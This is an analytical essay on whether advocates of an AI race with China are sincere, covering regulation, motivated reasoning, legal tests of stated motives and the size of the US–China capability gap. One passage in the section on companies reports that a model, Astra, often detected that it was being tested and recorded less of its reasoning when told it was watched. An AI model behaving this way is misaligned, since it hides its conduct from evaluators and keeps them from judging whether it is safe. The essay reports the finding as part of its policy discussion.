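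None of these measures limits how fast either country develops AI, but they show that some race advocates will cooperate with China when they give up little by doing so. Bessent is the clearest example, because he described a Chinese lead as the worst possible outcome and still helped build a channel that could reduce the danger for both countries. A sincere advocate might do this because accidents and misunderstandings threaten the United States too, but a strategic advocate could support it just as easily, because a hotline requires nothing of American companies.

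Beijing has behaved similarly. Its ministry rejected Amodei's essay, but its negotiators kept talking. The state newspaper China Daily argued that the two countries should cooperate on dangers that neither could manage alone, and Chinese regulators have warned that AI may develop beyond human control. These talks count against American claims that China will never discuss AI safety, but not against claims that it will never accept a binding limit, since nobody has got it to accept one.

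### What the companies did

Embedded evaluators are the most concrete result. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported that Anthropic had begun working with them and noted that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended similar steps. Trump had signed that accord in September with the heads of six companies, including Meta's Zuckerberg, and the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". So within weeks of calling fear of AI a hoax, Trump accepted some oversight, as long as it was voluntary and did not require a slower pace.

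The evaluators have had less access than Amodei promised in September. In early December, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi praised Anthropic and OpenAI for letting them in but wrote that neither company was giving them fully employee-like access. One reason was that both had trade secrets to protect. A company acting in good faith would also want to protect its secrets.

Pausing training is more expensive. After OpenAI found that its model Astra was extremely good at hacking, it stopped its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, calls the pause admirable but reports that in later tests Astra could tell around half the time that it was being tested, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI that they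 could not say whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

The pause required a sacrifice, which is evidence that OpenAI took the danger of a security failure seriously. It is weaker evidence that the company would accept a general slowdown, because OpenAI had an immediate problem of its own to fix and resumed once it thought the problem was fixed. Rodriguez also notes that since 2025 OpenAI's safety rules have allowed it to loosen its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first check that the overall risk has really changed, and it must publicly admit that it is loosening them. A release by an American competitor would be enough, since the clause does not mention China.

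### Did Anthropic want to capture the regulators?

Critics of the slowdown also accuse its advocates of hiding their motives. After Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay in October 2025 about his own fear of AI, Sacks accused the company of regulatory capture, saying it stoked fear to burden smaller companies. The New Indian Express cites George Stigler, who argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. Stigler's theory also answers Trump's question about why business leaders would ask for regulation. They may expect it to hurt their competitors more than it hurts them.

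Amodei replied to Sacks in a public statement that month. He said that SB 53, the California safety law Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. This answers the charge well as Sacks made it, but it does not rule out an interest in burdening large competitors, or small ones about to become large.

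The charge came up again in September 2026, when Trent (2026) wrote in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that slowing the frontier "functions like a moat" for Anthropic. The charge has some merit, because a company in the lead loses less from a coordinated slowdown than from a free race in which others might overtake it. Amodei also promised that companies need not lose their commercial advantage by pacing. But Musk supported the plan even though his company was behind Anthropic and OpenAI. Either he did not see it as a moat, or he hoped the leaders would slow down while he caught up.

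Amodei's legislative proposals of November are better evidence, because they can be compared with what a company seeking regulatory capture would request. Such a company would probably want one federal rule that overrides state laws and protects it from lawsuits. OpenAI asked for roughly that in 2025. Amodei instead wrote that federal law should mostly be a minimum that states can exceed, and that companies that comply with it should remain liable for harm they cause. Anthropic has not yet had to operate under those terms, but they would expose it to more regulation and lawsuits, which makes the charge of capture less likely to be true.

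### The stock-market listing

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his September essay, and press reports put the company's expected value at about $2 trillion. The essay could have helped the sale by presenting AI as immensely powerful and Anthropic as the responsible company that understands it. Trent describes existential risk as marketing for Anthropic.

The chief executive of a company about to be listed would normally avoid telling investors that its main product should improve more slowly. The timing of Amodei's essay also has other explanations. The independent report on the Hugging Face attack had appeared on 26 August, and Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone. Amodei had been publishing research on AI risks since 2016, long before he had shares to sell. His interest in the listing is a reason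 to check what he says about Anthropic's safety record, but it is weak evidence of whether he believes his own warning.

### Containing China

Chinese officials and state media made a different accusation. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes China Daily's claim that the plan was meant to blunt China's progress in AI, win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic. The newspaper also complained that a global framework which excluded China was not global. That complaint is unfair, because the third step of Amodei's plan seeks agreements with authoritarian governments, but China Daily was right that he wanted to hold China back.

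Containing China is an open part of his plan, so it is wrong to call it the secret purpose. He asked for chip controls in the September essay, and in November he wanted international coordination "while also holding the line on export controls". Containment also doesn't explain why he would ask American companies to slow down, since that alone would help China catch up. Beijing has its own reason to dismiss a proposal paired with a demand to cut off its chips.

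### Anthropic's own race clause

Anthropic's conduct in February 2026 is harder to reconcile with its call for restraint. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped that promise for cases where it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace.

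This is a race argument about companies, and outsiders can read it in two ways. Anthropic may sincerely think that stopping alone is useless, in which case it made sense to call for everyone to slow down together. Or it may prefer promises that never require it to fall behind. The February policy and the September essay fit both readings, since neither required Anthropic to slow down alone.

In November, Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and gave three reasons: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he thinks people can build it safely. Only the first reason would disappear if China joined the pause. thezvi has asked him to clarify his position by saying whether he would want an indefinite pause that included everyone, a question that other race advocates also face, and suspects that he would not. If so, China is one of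 Amodei's reasons for building AI, but he would continue even if China stopped.

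## How far can motives be read from public statements?

The suspicion that Amodei would keep building AI even if China stopped comes from an essay in which he gave three reasons for opposing a pause. The list shows which reasons he is willing to give in public, but not how much each one matters to him. Most of what race advocates have said about China has the same limitation.

### Why the words settle so little

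Someone who uses the national-security argument strategically has good reason to sound sincere, so reading speeches by executives at Nvidia, OpenAI or Anthropic more closely is of limited help in identifying their motives.

A speaker may also have several motives that would each be enough to explain their position. David Sacks, for example, may oppose AI regulation both because he worries about competition with China and because he dislikes regulation. If either motive would be enough, he would keep his position after losing the other. A critic who imagined him losing only the worry about China would call that worry a cover. It is fairer to ask whether each motive would be enough by itself, but nobody can observe what position Sacks would take if he didn't dislike regulation.

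Companies' motives are harder still to read, because their members don't share a single motive. Greg Brockman, for example, funded a super PAC whose campaign some of his OpenAI colleagues protested. When OpenAI cites China in a letter to the government, the person who drafted it and the executive who signed it may have different reasons for wanting it to succeed, and some of their colleagues may hope it fails. Asking why a particular person made a particular decision is more likely to produce an answer than asking what OpenAI wants.

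### How people come to believe what suits them

Even an honest speaker can be wrong about why they believe something. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) argued that people who want to reach a conclusion search their memory for facts and rules that support it, without noticing that they are being selective. But she argued that they adopt the conclusion only if they can find a justification that would persuade a neutral observer.

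In one of Kunda's experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, and women showed it only when the article described the risk as serious. Heavy consumers of both sexes presumably knew similar things about caffeine, so the women's doubts probably came from not wanting the article to be true.

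In another experiment, people learned that a man had got a perfect score on a sample of history questions. Some expected to be his partner in a trivia game, and others expected to play against him. His future partners rated his ability higher than his future opponents did. The opponents also thought that luck mattered more and that the average student was better at such questions, which made his score less impressive. Yet even they rated him above average. Kunda found the same limit when students heard that introversion helps people succeed academically. Extraverts began to see themselves as less extraverted, but still as extraverts.

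People who estimate China's strength are in a similar position to the trivia players. A company that wants subsidies gains if China looks strong, and a company that wants to sell chips there gains if the chips look harmless. Kunda's results suggest that the companies' leaders could shift an estimate in a convenient direction without lying, but only as far as the evidence allowed, and the evidence on Chinese AI is ambiguous enough to allow a wide range of estimates.

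Recognising motivated reasoning is difficult even in a laboratory. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) explain in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* that people usually want their existing beliefs to be true. Someone who rejects an unwelcome study may be protecting a wish, or may already have had good reasons to doubt it. The review cites a 2024 experiment that measured wishes and earlier beliefs separately and found that both biased people's judgments. Outsiders cannot separate the two in Jensen Huang, whose financial interest and long career both favoured the same view of chip exports.

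Debating competitions avoid part of this problem because the organisers assign sides at random. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, found that experienced debaters came to believe facts that favoured their assigned side and grew more confident in its position. The effect was smaller than in laboratory studies, but it persisted through an hour of argument and a tenfold increase in the reward for accuracy.

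If lobbyists respond as the debaters did, someone who first cites China because it persuades people may come to believe the argument. The debaters argued in a competition rather than over a career, so years of advocacy could have a larger or smaller lasting effect. But a judgment about a speaker's motives may hold only for a particular time. Sam Altman could have been making a sales pitch to intelligence officials in 2017 and have meant what he said about China in 2025.

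### Studying the argument instead of the speaker

In *Twisting tongues and twisting arms* (2007), the political scientists Ronald Krebs and Patrick Jackson call questions about motives unanswerable and recommend that scholars instead study "what actors say, in what contexts, and to what audiences".

In Krebs and Jackson's model, a speaker offers a frame, which defines what kind of issue it is, and an implication, the policy that supposedly follows. An opponent can dispute either one. But an opponent who cannot find a reply the audience would accept may have to give way without being persuaded, which Krebs and Jackson call rhetorical coercion. Their main case is the Druze, an Arab minority in Israel whose men serve in the army. Druze leaders argued that people who carry the burdens of citizenship deserve its full rights. Israeli politicians had long linked rights to military service, so they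 found the claim hard to reject in public, whatever they privately thought.

Framing AI as a race with China might imply that a state safety law must be scrapped. Amodei accepts much of that framing but disputes the implication. Marc Andreessen's story about officials who changed their tone once China came up is weak evidence of his own motives but useful evidence of how the framing affects an audience.

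Krebs and Jackson go too far in calling questions about motives unanswerable. Process tracing can sometimes identify motives when people leave records of a decision, as OpenAI's founders did in their emails. Krebs and Jackson could reply that emails are also written to influence an audience, but people have different reasons to pretend in front of different audiences, so a concern that they repeat where it brings them no advantage deserves more trust. Some decisions also require knowing people's motives. For example, an official negotiating a slowdown needs to predict who would support it if China agreed, and cannot do so by studying rhetoric alone.

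### AI nationalism in the Senate hearings

Rachel Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* studies how speakers framed AI in six oversight hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The 21 witnesses gave about 15 hours of testimony. Leach grouped passages by theme to identify ideas about AI that speakers shared. Three stood out: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies are doing necessary work that promotes the country's values and interests. Leach calls the third idea AI nationalism.

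Both company witnesses and senators tied AI to American ideals. Rijul Gupta, who runs the company DeepMedia, warned against copying China's state-driven approach to regulation and contrasted it with America's market-driven one. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, wanted senators to balance concerns about national security and misuse against preserving the American lead. Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, worried that China was building AI to reinforce the values of its Communist Party, and asked how to promote AI that strengthens democracy. Leach concludes that tying AI to American ideals shuts out criticism.

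The quotations show that both groups used the frame, but they are weaker evidence of its effects. Leach chose representative examples and did not count how often each theme came up, so readers cannot compare company witnesses with professors. In the findings, ten of sixteen witnesses are from industry, while the appendix lists all 21 and links about half of them to the technology industry at the time. The examples also do not establish that senators learned the idea from companies, since a commission set up by Congress had warned about Chinese AI in 2021. The speakers drew different conclusions from the frame. Gupta also told senators that "something needs to be done", and Coons was asking how to shape AI, not how to speed it up.

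Leach also finds a contradiction in the industry's testimony, which presented AI as unstoppable and yet so fragile that heavy regulation could hold it back. The race argument can resolve this contradiction, because AI could be unstoppable worldwide and still be easy to drive out of one country. That may be part of why the argument appeals to people who oppose regulation.

Without judging anyone's sincerity, a study of rhetoric can show how a claim loses its qualifications as others repeat it. Leach does this with statements about curing cancer. At the first hearing, Altman said OpenAI hoped to help cure cancer one day but that its current systems could not. At the second, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Researchers could trace claims about China in the same way, from a company's testimony to a senator's speech.

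### Can a speaker be held to a stated reason?

The political theorist Jon Elster thinks that even insincere appeals to the public interest can do some good, an effect he called the "civilizing force of hypocrisy". His *Strategic Uses of Argument* (1995) draws on the assemblies that wrote constitutions in Philadelphia in 1787 and in Paris from 1789. Delegates who wanted something for themselves or their own group could not expect others to agree on that ground, so they had to "substitute the language of impartial argument for the language of self-interest", in a phrase Damele quotes in *Argumentative Hypocrisy and Constituent Debates*.

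Elster describes two ways in which appealing to a principle in public restrains a speaker. Someone who adopts a principle because it suits them will look like an opportunist if they drop it when it no longer does. A principle that matches their interests perfectly will arouse suspicion, so they may have to choose one that partly works against them. Both pressures can move a proposal closer to what an impartial person would want.

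Ordinary disapproval of hypocrites supports the first pressure. *The Function of Hypocrisy Norms* models this as costly signaling. When people condemn anyone who professes a principle and breaks it, professing the principle is riskier for pretenders than for those who intend to keep it. This makes public statements more reliable, but only if somebody notices the inconsistency and penalizes the speaker.

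A company that cites national security accepts premises that others can use. If its models are so important that China must not take the lead, they are also worth stealing. The company would then struggle to argue against requirements to guard them from spies, report break-ins or refuse customers with ties to the Chinese state. Leopold Aschenbrenner made this argument in earnest when he demanded tighter security at AI laboratories.

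Unlike most appeals to the public interest, the race argument also gives companies an objection to almost any duty, because duties take time and a company can say that the delay would let China win. This objection has some force against a long safety review but much less against a duty to protect models from theft, because the United States gains little from a model that China has stolen. Race advocates are therefore easier to hold to security duties than to most others.

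Companies also face less punishment for inconsistency than delegates did in Elster's assemblies. Delegates in Philadelphia argued with the same people for almost four months, while a company can send its warning about China to one office and its objections to security rules to another. Officials can make up for this by making benefits conditional on duties. For example, a law could give AI developers faster permits for data centres and withdraw them from any developer that failed a security inspection. A company that had cited China when asking for the permits would then have to accept the inspection or explain its refusal.

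### How a court and a trade panel judged stated reasons

Institutions often have to judge an official reason without knowing what the officials privately wanted. Two decisions from 2019 did this in different ways.

In March 2018 Wilbur Ross, the US commerce secretary, announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Opponents feared the question would discourage immigrants from responding. In *Department of Commerce v. New York*, the Supreme Court compared Ross's explanation with his department's documents. Ross had wanted the question since shortly after taking office, and his staff had looked for another department to request it. They had also contributed heavily to the Justice Department's letter requesting the question, much as AT&T had supplied the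 material for a defence secretary's letter in 1953. The Justice Department then declined to discuss other ways of getting the data.

Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for a 5–4 majority, found that the stated reason "seems to have been contrived". The Court sent the decision back, and the administration dropped the question. The Court also held, however, that Ross had the authority to add the question and could reasonably have done so on the evidence before him. Under its rule, judges may not reject an official's reason merely because the official also had unstated ones. But Ross's only stated reason did not explain what he had done, and the Court never determined his real reason.

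Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the Court had never overturned an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. He thought political opponents could now easily challenge decisions by alleging hidden motives. The majority answered that courts require agencies to explain themselves so that judges and the public can examine the explanation, and that this examination is pointless if the agency may invent one.

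A World Trade Organization panel dealt with a government's security claim in *Russia—Traffic in Transit*. Ukraine complained that Russia had restricted Ukrainian goods from crossing its territory on their way to Central Asia. Russia relied on an exception in the world trade rules that lets a government take action "it considers necessary" for its essential security interests during a war or other international emergency. Russia argued that nobody else could review its decision. The panel disagreed and examined three things:

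1. Whether there was a war or other emergency in international relations, which the panel decided for itself.
2. Whether Russia had identified its security interest in good faith and was not just relabelling a trade interest. A government must be more specific the further the emergency is from armed conflict.
3. Whether the restrictions had at least a plausible link to that interest.

The panel ruled for Russia, finding that Russia's relations with Ukraine had been in an emergency since 2014 and that the restrictions were not implausible as security measures. It did not investigate what Russian officials privately wanted, so a government with a hidden commercial motive could pass the same test.

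In 2020 another panel applied the same approach to Saudi Arabia and rejected part of its national-security defense. Saudi Arabia had kept a Qatari company from hiring Saudi lawyers and had not prosecuted a broadcaster that pirated the company's sports channels. It pointed to its break in relations with Qatar. The panel accepted that this could explain the restriction on hiring lawyers, but it saw no connection between national security and leaving the pirates unpunished.

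### Both tests applied to the copyright request

OpenAI's 2025 request for free use of copyrighted works in training is a useful test of these methods. Officials who receive such a request can ask the same questions, even though neither method legally applies to OpenAI, which is not a federal agency or a government.

The Supreme Court's approach would be to compare the China argument with OpenAI's record. In 2023 the company defended the practice without relying on China. That does not make the later reason contrived, because OpenAI had stated its earlier reason openly and both could be true. Under the Court's rule, a second motive would not be enough to condemn the first.

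OpenAI's response to alternatives would reveal more about its motives, as the Justice Department's did. Suppose the government let developers train on any published work if they paid its owner a standard fee. Chinese developers would no longer have access to material that American developers lacked. If OpenAI still refused, it would be objecting to the fee, and it would need to show that the fee was high enough to slow its research. Without that evidence, officials could reasonably conclude that the company cared more about the cost than about the race.

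A trade panel using the same approach would first consider how close the emergency is to armed conflict. The United States and China are rivals but not close to armed conflict in the way that Russia and Ukraine were, so OpenAI would have to describe the threatened security interest precisely. When it warned that the race would be "effectively over," OpenAI did not specify whether the United States would lose military strength, the contest to build AGI, or sales abroad.

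OpenAI would have less trouble showing a plausible link to national security, at least for its most capable models. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of text, and losing much of it could make the models worse. But the exemption OpenAI wanted would also protect a company that trains a model on songs to sell background music. That use has no more evident connection to national security than the pirated sports broadcasts had.

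A narrower exemption would fit the stated reason better. It could cover only models that the government uses for defence or intelligence, and only if their developers protect them against theft. OpenAI might reasonably object that it cannot always predict which model an agency will want. But if it rejected every version that excluded its ordinary commercial products, officials would have reason to treat the request as mainly commercial, even if its executives sincerely feared China.

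## When does the speaker's motive matter to the argument?

An official who decides that OpenAI wants its copyright exemption mainly for commercial reasons still has to work out whether American developers would fall behind without it, because the company could be seeking profit and also be right about the race. Its motive matters only when the official cannot check the claim and has to rely on the company's word.

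### Arguments and testimony

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from, without examining the claim itself, is called the genetic fallacy. The nineteenth-century chemist August Kekulé said that the ring shape of the benzene molecule came to him in a dream about a snake biting its own tail. Dreams are a poor guide to chemistry, but other chemists could test the idea, so its origin did not matter.

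The same applies to Alexandr Wang's claim that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. According to figures cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, private investors put $109 billion into American AI in 2024 and $9.3 billion into Chinese AI. The claim is therefore wrong about private money, whatever contracts Wang hoped to win. It might be right about military spending, but China publishes little about that. Most listeners have only Wang's word for it, so his interest in winning contracts becomes relevant.

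Race advocates often ask to be trusted on claims that listeners cannot check. Officials cite secret intelligence, companies describe models they have not released, and in 2017 Sam Altman reportedly told intelligence officials about a Chinese programme without giving evidence. In such cases, listeners need to know how likely the speaker would be to give the same warning if there were no threat.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener thinks a threat is 30 per cent likely to be real. In 1,000 such cases, 300 of the threats would be real. A neutral speaker who warns of 90 per cent of real threats and 10 per cent of unreal ones would give 270 correct warnings and 70 false ones, so a warning should raise the listener's belief to 270/340, or about 79 per cent. A speaker who profits from alarm might warn of 95 per cent of real threats and 85 per cent of unreal ones. That would produce 285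 correct warnings and 595 false ones, so a warning should raise the listener's belief only to about 32 per cent.

| Speaker | Warns if the threat is real | Warns if it is not | Belief after a warning | Belief after a denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 90% | 10% | 79% | 4.5% |
| Interested | 95% | 85% | 32% | 12.5% |

An interested speaker's warning barely raises the listener's belief in the threat, but it doesn't lower it. Critics who treat a warning from a chip company or a defence contractor as a sign that the threat is false are therefore mistaken. Five independent warnings from interested speakers would raise the listener's belief to only about 43 per cent, far less than one neutral warning would.

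An interested speaker's denial is more informative than their warning because it goes against their interest. The denial lowers the listener's belief in the claim from 30 to 12.5 per cent, though a neutral speaker's denial would lower it further.

None of these figures depends on the interested speaker lying. Someone who honestly sees danger everywhere would give just as many false warnings. Air Force intelligence seems to have believed its high estimates of Soviet missiles, but that did not make them more accurate. For a listener who cannot check a claim, the speaker's record is therefore more useful than a judgment about their sincerity.

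### Is China racing to AGI?

Much of the race argument does not require trusting anyone's word. Its first premise is that a rival is racing to build or spread powerful AI. In the AGI version, the rival is the Chinese state, Chinese companies or both.

China's official plans offer little support for the idea that the state is racing to AGI. The AI+ Initiative, which Transformer calls the country's most comprehensive blueprint for AI, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. It aims to spread AI across many industries, and its most urgent concerns are the economy and an ageing population. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, mentions general AI but promises only that China will "explore development paths" for it. Even that may be a weaker commitment than it seems, because the Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence".

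However, a published plan shows only what a government chooses to say, and a government that was racing might prefer not to announce it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* notes that Beijing's internal discussions are closed to outsiders, so scholars have to infer its intentions from public statements and changes in the rules. Some of those statements sound like evidence of a race, though a leader could say the same about any important industry. In 2018 Xi Jinping told senior party officials to take the high ground in core AI technologies, and in 2025 he called AI "a strategic technology".

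A government's spending is harder to disguise than its intentions. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin estimated that the United States spends over $1 trillion a year on AI and China $50 billion to $80 billion. His earlier article put the American figure lower, at more than $800 billion, which is still at least ten times the Chinese one. These are rough estimates, and low spending does not prove low ambition, since Chinese developers cannot buy all the chips they want. But Beijing has not pooled the computing power it has, and it discouraged its companies from buying the H200 chips that Washington offered them. A government racing desperately for AGI would probably have done the opposite.

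Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. Transformer reports that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu (also called Z.ai) and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. But Graylin thinks only one or two Chinese laboratories share the American outlook. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, including its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Several prominent Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, thinks AGI must be able to act in the physical world.

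The evidence for a race among companies is much stronger than the evidence for a race to AGI led by the Chinese state. This could change quickly, because Beijing can direct its companies when it thinks vital interests are at stake, as Graylin acknowledges.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

A rival that is not racing for AGI could still be close to building it. In 2026 several organisations tried to measure the gap between the best American and Chinese models. One was CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the US government. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports an estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives later figures from the research group Epoch AI and the testing company Artificial Analysis.

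| When | Who | Chinese models | Distance from the best American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Spring 2026 | Graylin | Leading models | 2 to 3 months |
| October 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3 per cent on the LiveBench test |
| By November 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM 5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| November 2026 | Artificial Analysis | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 47 points against 65 |

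These figures disagree less than they appear to, because a percentage and a number of months measure different things. DeepSeek scored 81.1 on LiveBench and the best Anthropic model scored 83.4. When several models score near the top of a test, a small difference can represent months of work. On the Artificial Analysis index, the best Chinese model was 28 per cent behind, partly because Artificial Analysis had recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse. Rankings also change quickly. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July and ninth by September.

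CAISI and Epoch separately estimated the gap at six to eight months, and their estimates are probably the best available. Tom's Hardware thinks the gap may be growing to nine months because Washington has limited Chinese access to rented chips and American companies have made their models harder to copy.

Copying also affects what the gap means. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They also said Moonshot AI had taken a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

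Outsiders largely have to trust the agencies on this. The advisory lists twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. One of them is GPT-5, which OpenAI did not release until August 2025. The dates as given do not fit, though the error may arise because DeepSeek later updated its models. Several Chinese laboratories deny relying on distillation. Graylin says that nearly all laboratories distill each other's models, including within the same country, and that Chinese researchers publish too much original work for copying to explain their progress.

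If the agencies are right, their finding partly undermines the fear that China will overtake the United States. A developer that depends on copying can get close to the best model but will struggle to surpass it. American companies could then protect some of their lead by guarding their models better, which does not require the government to remove any safety rules.

Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* finds that China's advantages in electricity, engineers and data, which advocates also cite, are much smaller than they look. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but its developers lack the advanced chips and memory to turn that power into computing. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Qian also asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States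 would have to be before it could safely slow down, and nobody had a clear answer.

### Does deregulation help win the race?

The race argument also assumes that safety rules would make the United States lose its lead. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri asks whether a country that drops its safety rules to win the race would end up more secure. He does not dispute that there is a race. A hostile reader might hold his post at Peking University against him, but anyone can check the evidence he sets out.

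Abiri identifies three assumptions that must all be true for deregulation to make the country safer. A burst of speed must produce a lasting lead, rules must slow developers enough to matter, and the security gained by coming first must outweigh the new dangers of moving fast.

He disputes the first assumption by citing a public ranking in which the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI. Ideas spread through published research, openly released models and people who change jobs, and the cost of running a model at a given level of performance fell 280-fold in two years. The 2026 estimates qualify this part of his case. Chinese models have kept pace without catching up, so the United States may be able to stay several months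 ahead for years, even though no single advance keeps it ahead for long.

His evidence that rules need not slow developers is mixed. He reports that a British scheme for testing new financial products under supervision cut approval times by 40 per cent, and that the typical American review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. Both examples compare a good rule with a slower one, not with having no rule. He also credits California's clean-car rules with helping to create Tesla, but those rules created demand for a new product, whereas a safety test mostly adds work to an existing one. He concedes that badly designed rules do harm, citing banking regulation that raised costs by over $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest.

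Abiri argues that China is not a lawless competitor, noting that its regulators held up Baidu's chatbot for about six months while they assessed its security. This example can also be used against his argument, because the delay was about as long as the entire American lead. However, the review delayed the chatbot's public release, not Baidu's research, and Abiri reports that most leading Chinese models later passed within weeks once companies knew what paperwork to submit.

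A rule's effect on the United States' lead over China depends on whether it delays releases or slows research. Suppose the lead is seven months. A test that holds back every American model for one month, while its developer keeps working on the next, would reduce the lead to six months and no further. A rule that makes American research 10 per cent slower would shrink the lead by 1.2 months every year, and China would catch up in just under six years. Companies that object to a rule should be able to say whether it delays releases or slows research.

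On the third assumption, Abiri argues that racing without rules makes every country less safe. AI could soon make cyberattacks and disinformation cheaper, then help small groups build biological weapons, and eventually escape human control. Because a rival can steal a model or build something similar within months, a country that races without safeguards may be developing dangerous capabilities for its enemies as well.

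A supporter of deregulation can reply that a lead of a few months might be enough. If AI systems can do most of the work of building their successors, as Amodei says they have begun to, a country seven months ahead could make years' worth of progress before its rival reached the same point. Abiri allows that the sacrifice might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits. AI's rapid spread also weakens the case for one country regulating alone. If Chinese developers will release a model with the same dangerous abilities eight months later, an American rule delays the danger by only eight months, and the United States may give up its lead to get that delay.

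Abiri answers part of the race argument by pointing out that researchers still cannot reliably control today's models, so the first country to build a much more powerful one might lose control of it. He also argues that early regulators often gained an advantage, and cites the treaty that banned chemical weapons. But many countries joined that treaty, so it is weak evidence about what happens to a country that regulates alone.

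The race argument is most convincing against rules that slow research for a long time. It is weak against rules that protect models from theft, because a stolen model ends the lead at once. It also does not count against measures outside the AI industry, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would help against a dangerous model from any country without delaying American developers. Even a reader who accepts that there is a race and distrusts China therefore has to judge each rule separately.

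### The costs of accusing people of bad faith

Accusations about motives can be useful when speakers ask to be trusted. The twelve former officials who warned that antitrust bills would help China were relying on their reputations as security experts, so their industry ties, once discovered, gave readers good reason to trust them less on that subject.

An accusation does more harm when it takes the place of an answer. Doug Kelly's charge that Bernie Sanders was falling for Chinese propaganda does not show whether the cooperation Sanders wanted would make AI safer. Graylin writes that the loudest believers in a decisive race are AI laboratories and investors who want lighter regulation and public money. His article would be just as strong without that sentence, because he also gives reasons to doubt that a lead would last.

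Every side can also make accusations of this kind. Abiri, Graylin and Transformer all have ties that a critic could cite, and the agencies that accused Chinese companies of distillation work for a government that wants to win the race. A reader who ignored everyone with a stake in AI would have almost nobody left to learn from, because most people who study it closely also work in it, invest in it or campaign about it.

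A critic risks little by calling an opponent insincere, so the accusation often tells a listener little too. If the critic would say this about nearly any opponent, it should barely change what a listener believes, like the interested speaker's warnings in the example.

False accusations can also drive away potential allies. A security hawk who fears Chinese spies may agree with safety advocates that AI laboratories need better protection. If those advocates keep calling the hawk a front for industry, the hawk is less likely to work with them on protecting the laboratories.

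### Remedies that need no verdict on motive

Governments can make advice from people with a stake in the outcome less harmful without deciding who is sincere. The simplest way is to require disclosure. The House of Representatives already asks private witnesses to report federal contracts and foreign government payments related to a hearing. It could also ask for their shareholdings in AI companies and their organisations' main donors. Fuller disclosure by advertisers and officials would have settled some arguments about the American Edge Project's donors and David Sacks's investments.

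Disclosing a conflict of interest is a weak safeguard by itself. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. When they had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more than when they did not, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. An official who learns that a witness on Chinese chips owns shares in Nvidia still needs another source of information about those chips.

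An independent assessment of the threat would help people judge the race argument. CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST, already publishes evaluations of Chinese models. It found that DeepSeek was eight months behind, which did not support the claim that China was about to overtake the United States. But NIST describes CAISI as industry's main contact in the government for AI testing and as part of an effort to advance American leadership. An assessor with no duty to promote the industry would be easier to trust.

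Such an assessor could publish its methods, record disagreements and track the accuracy of its forecasts. The intelligence estimate of September 1961 recorded the Air Force's dissent, so historians can now see who was wrong about the missile gap. When the evidence is secret, people with security clearances and no stake in the policy could examine the sources and report how far the evidence supports the public claim.

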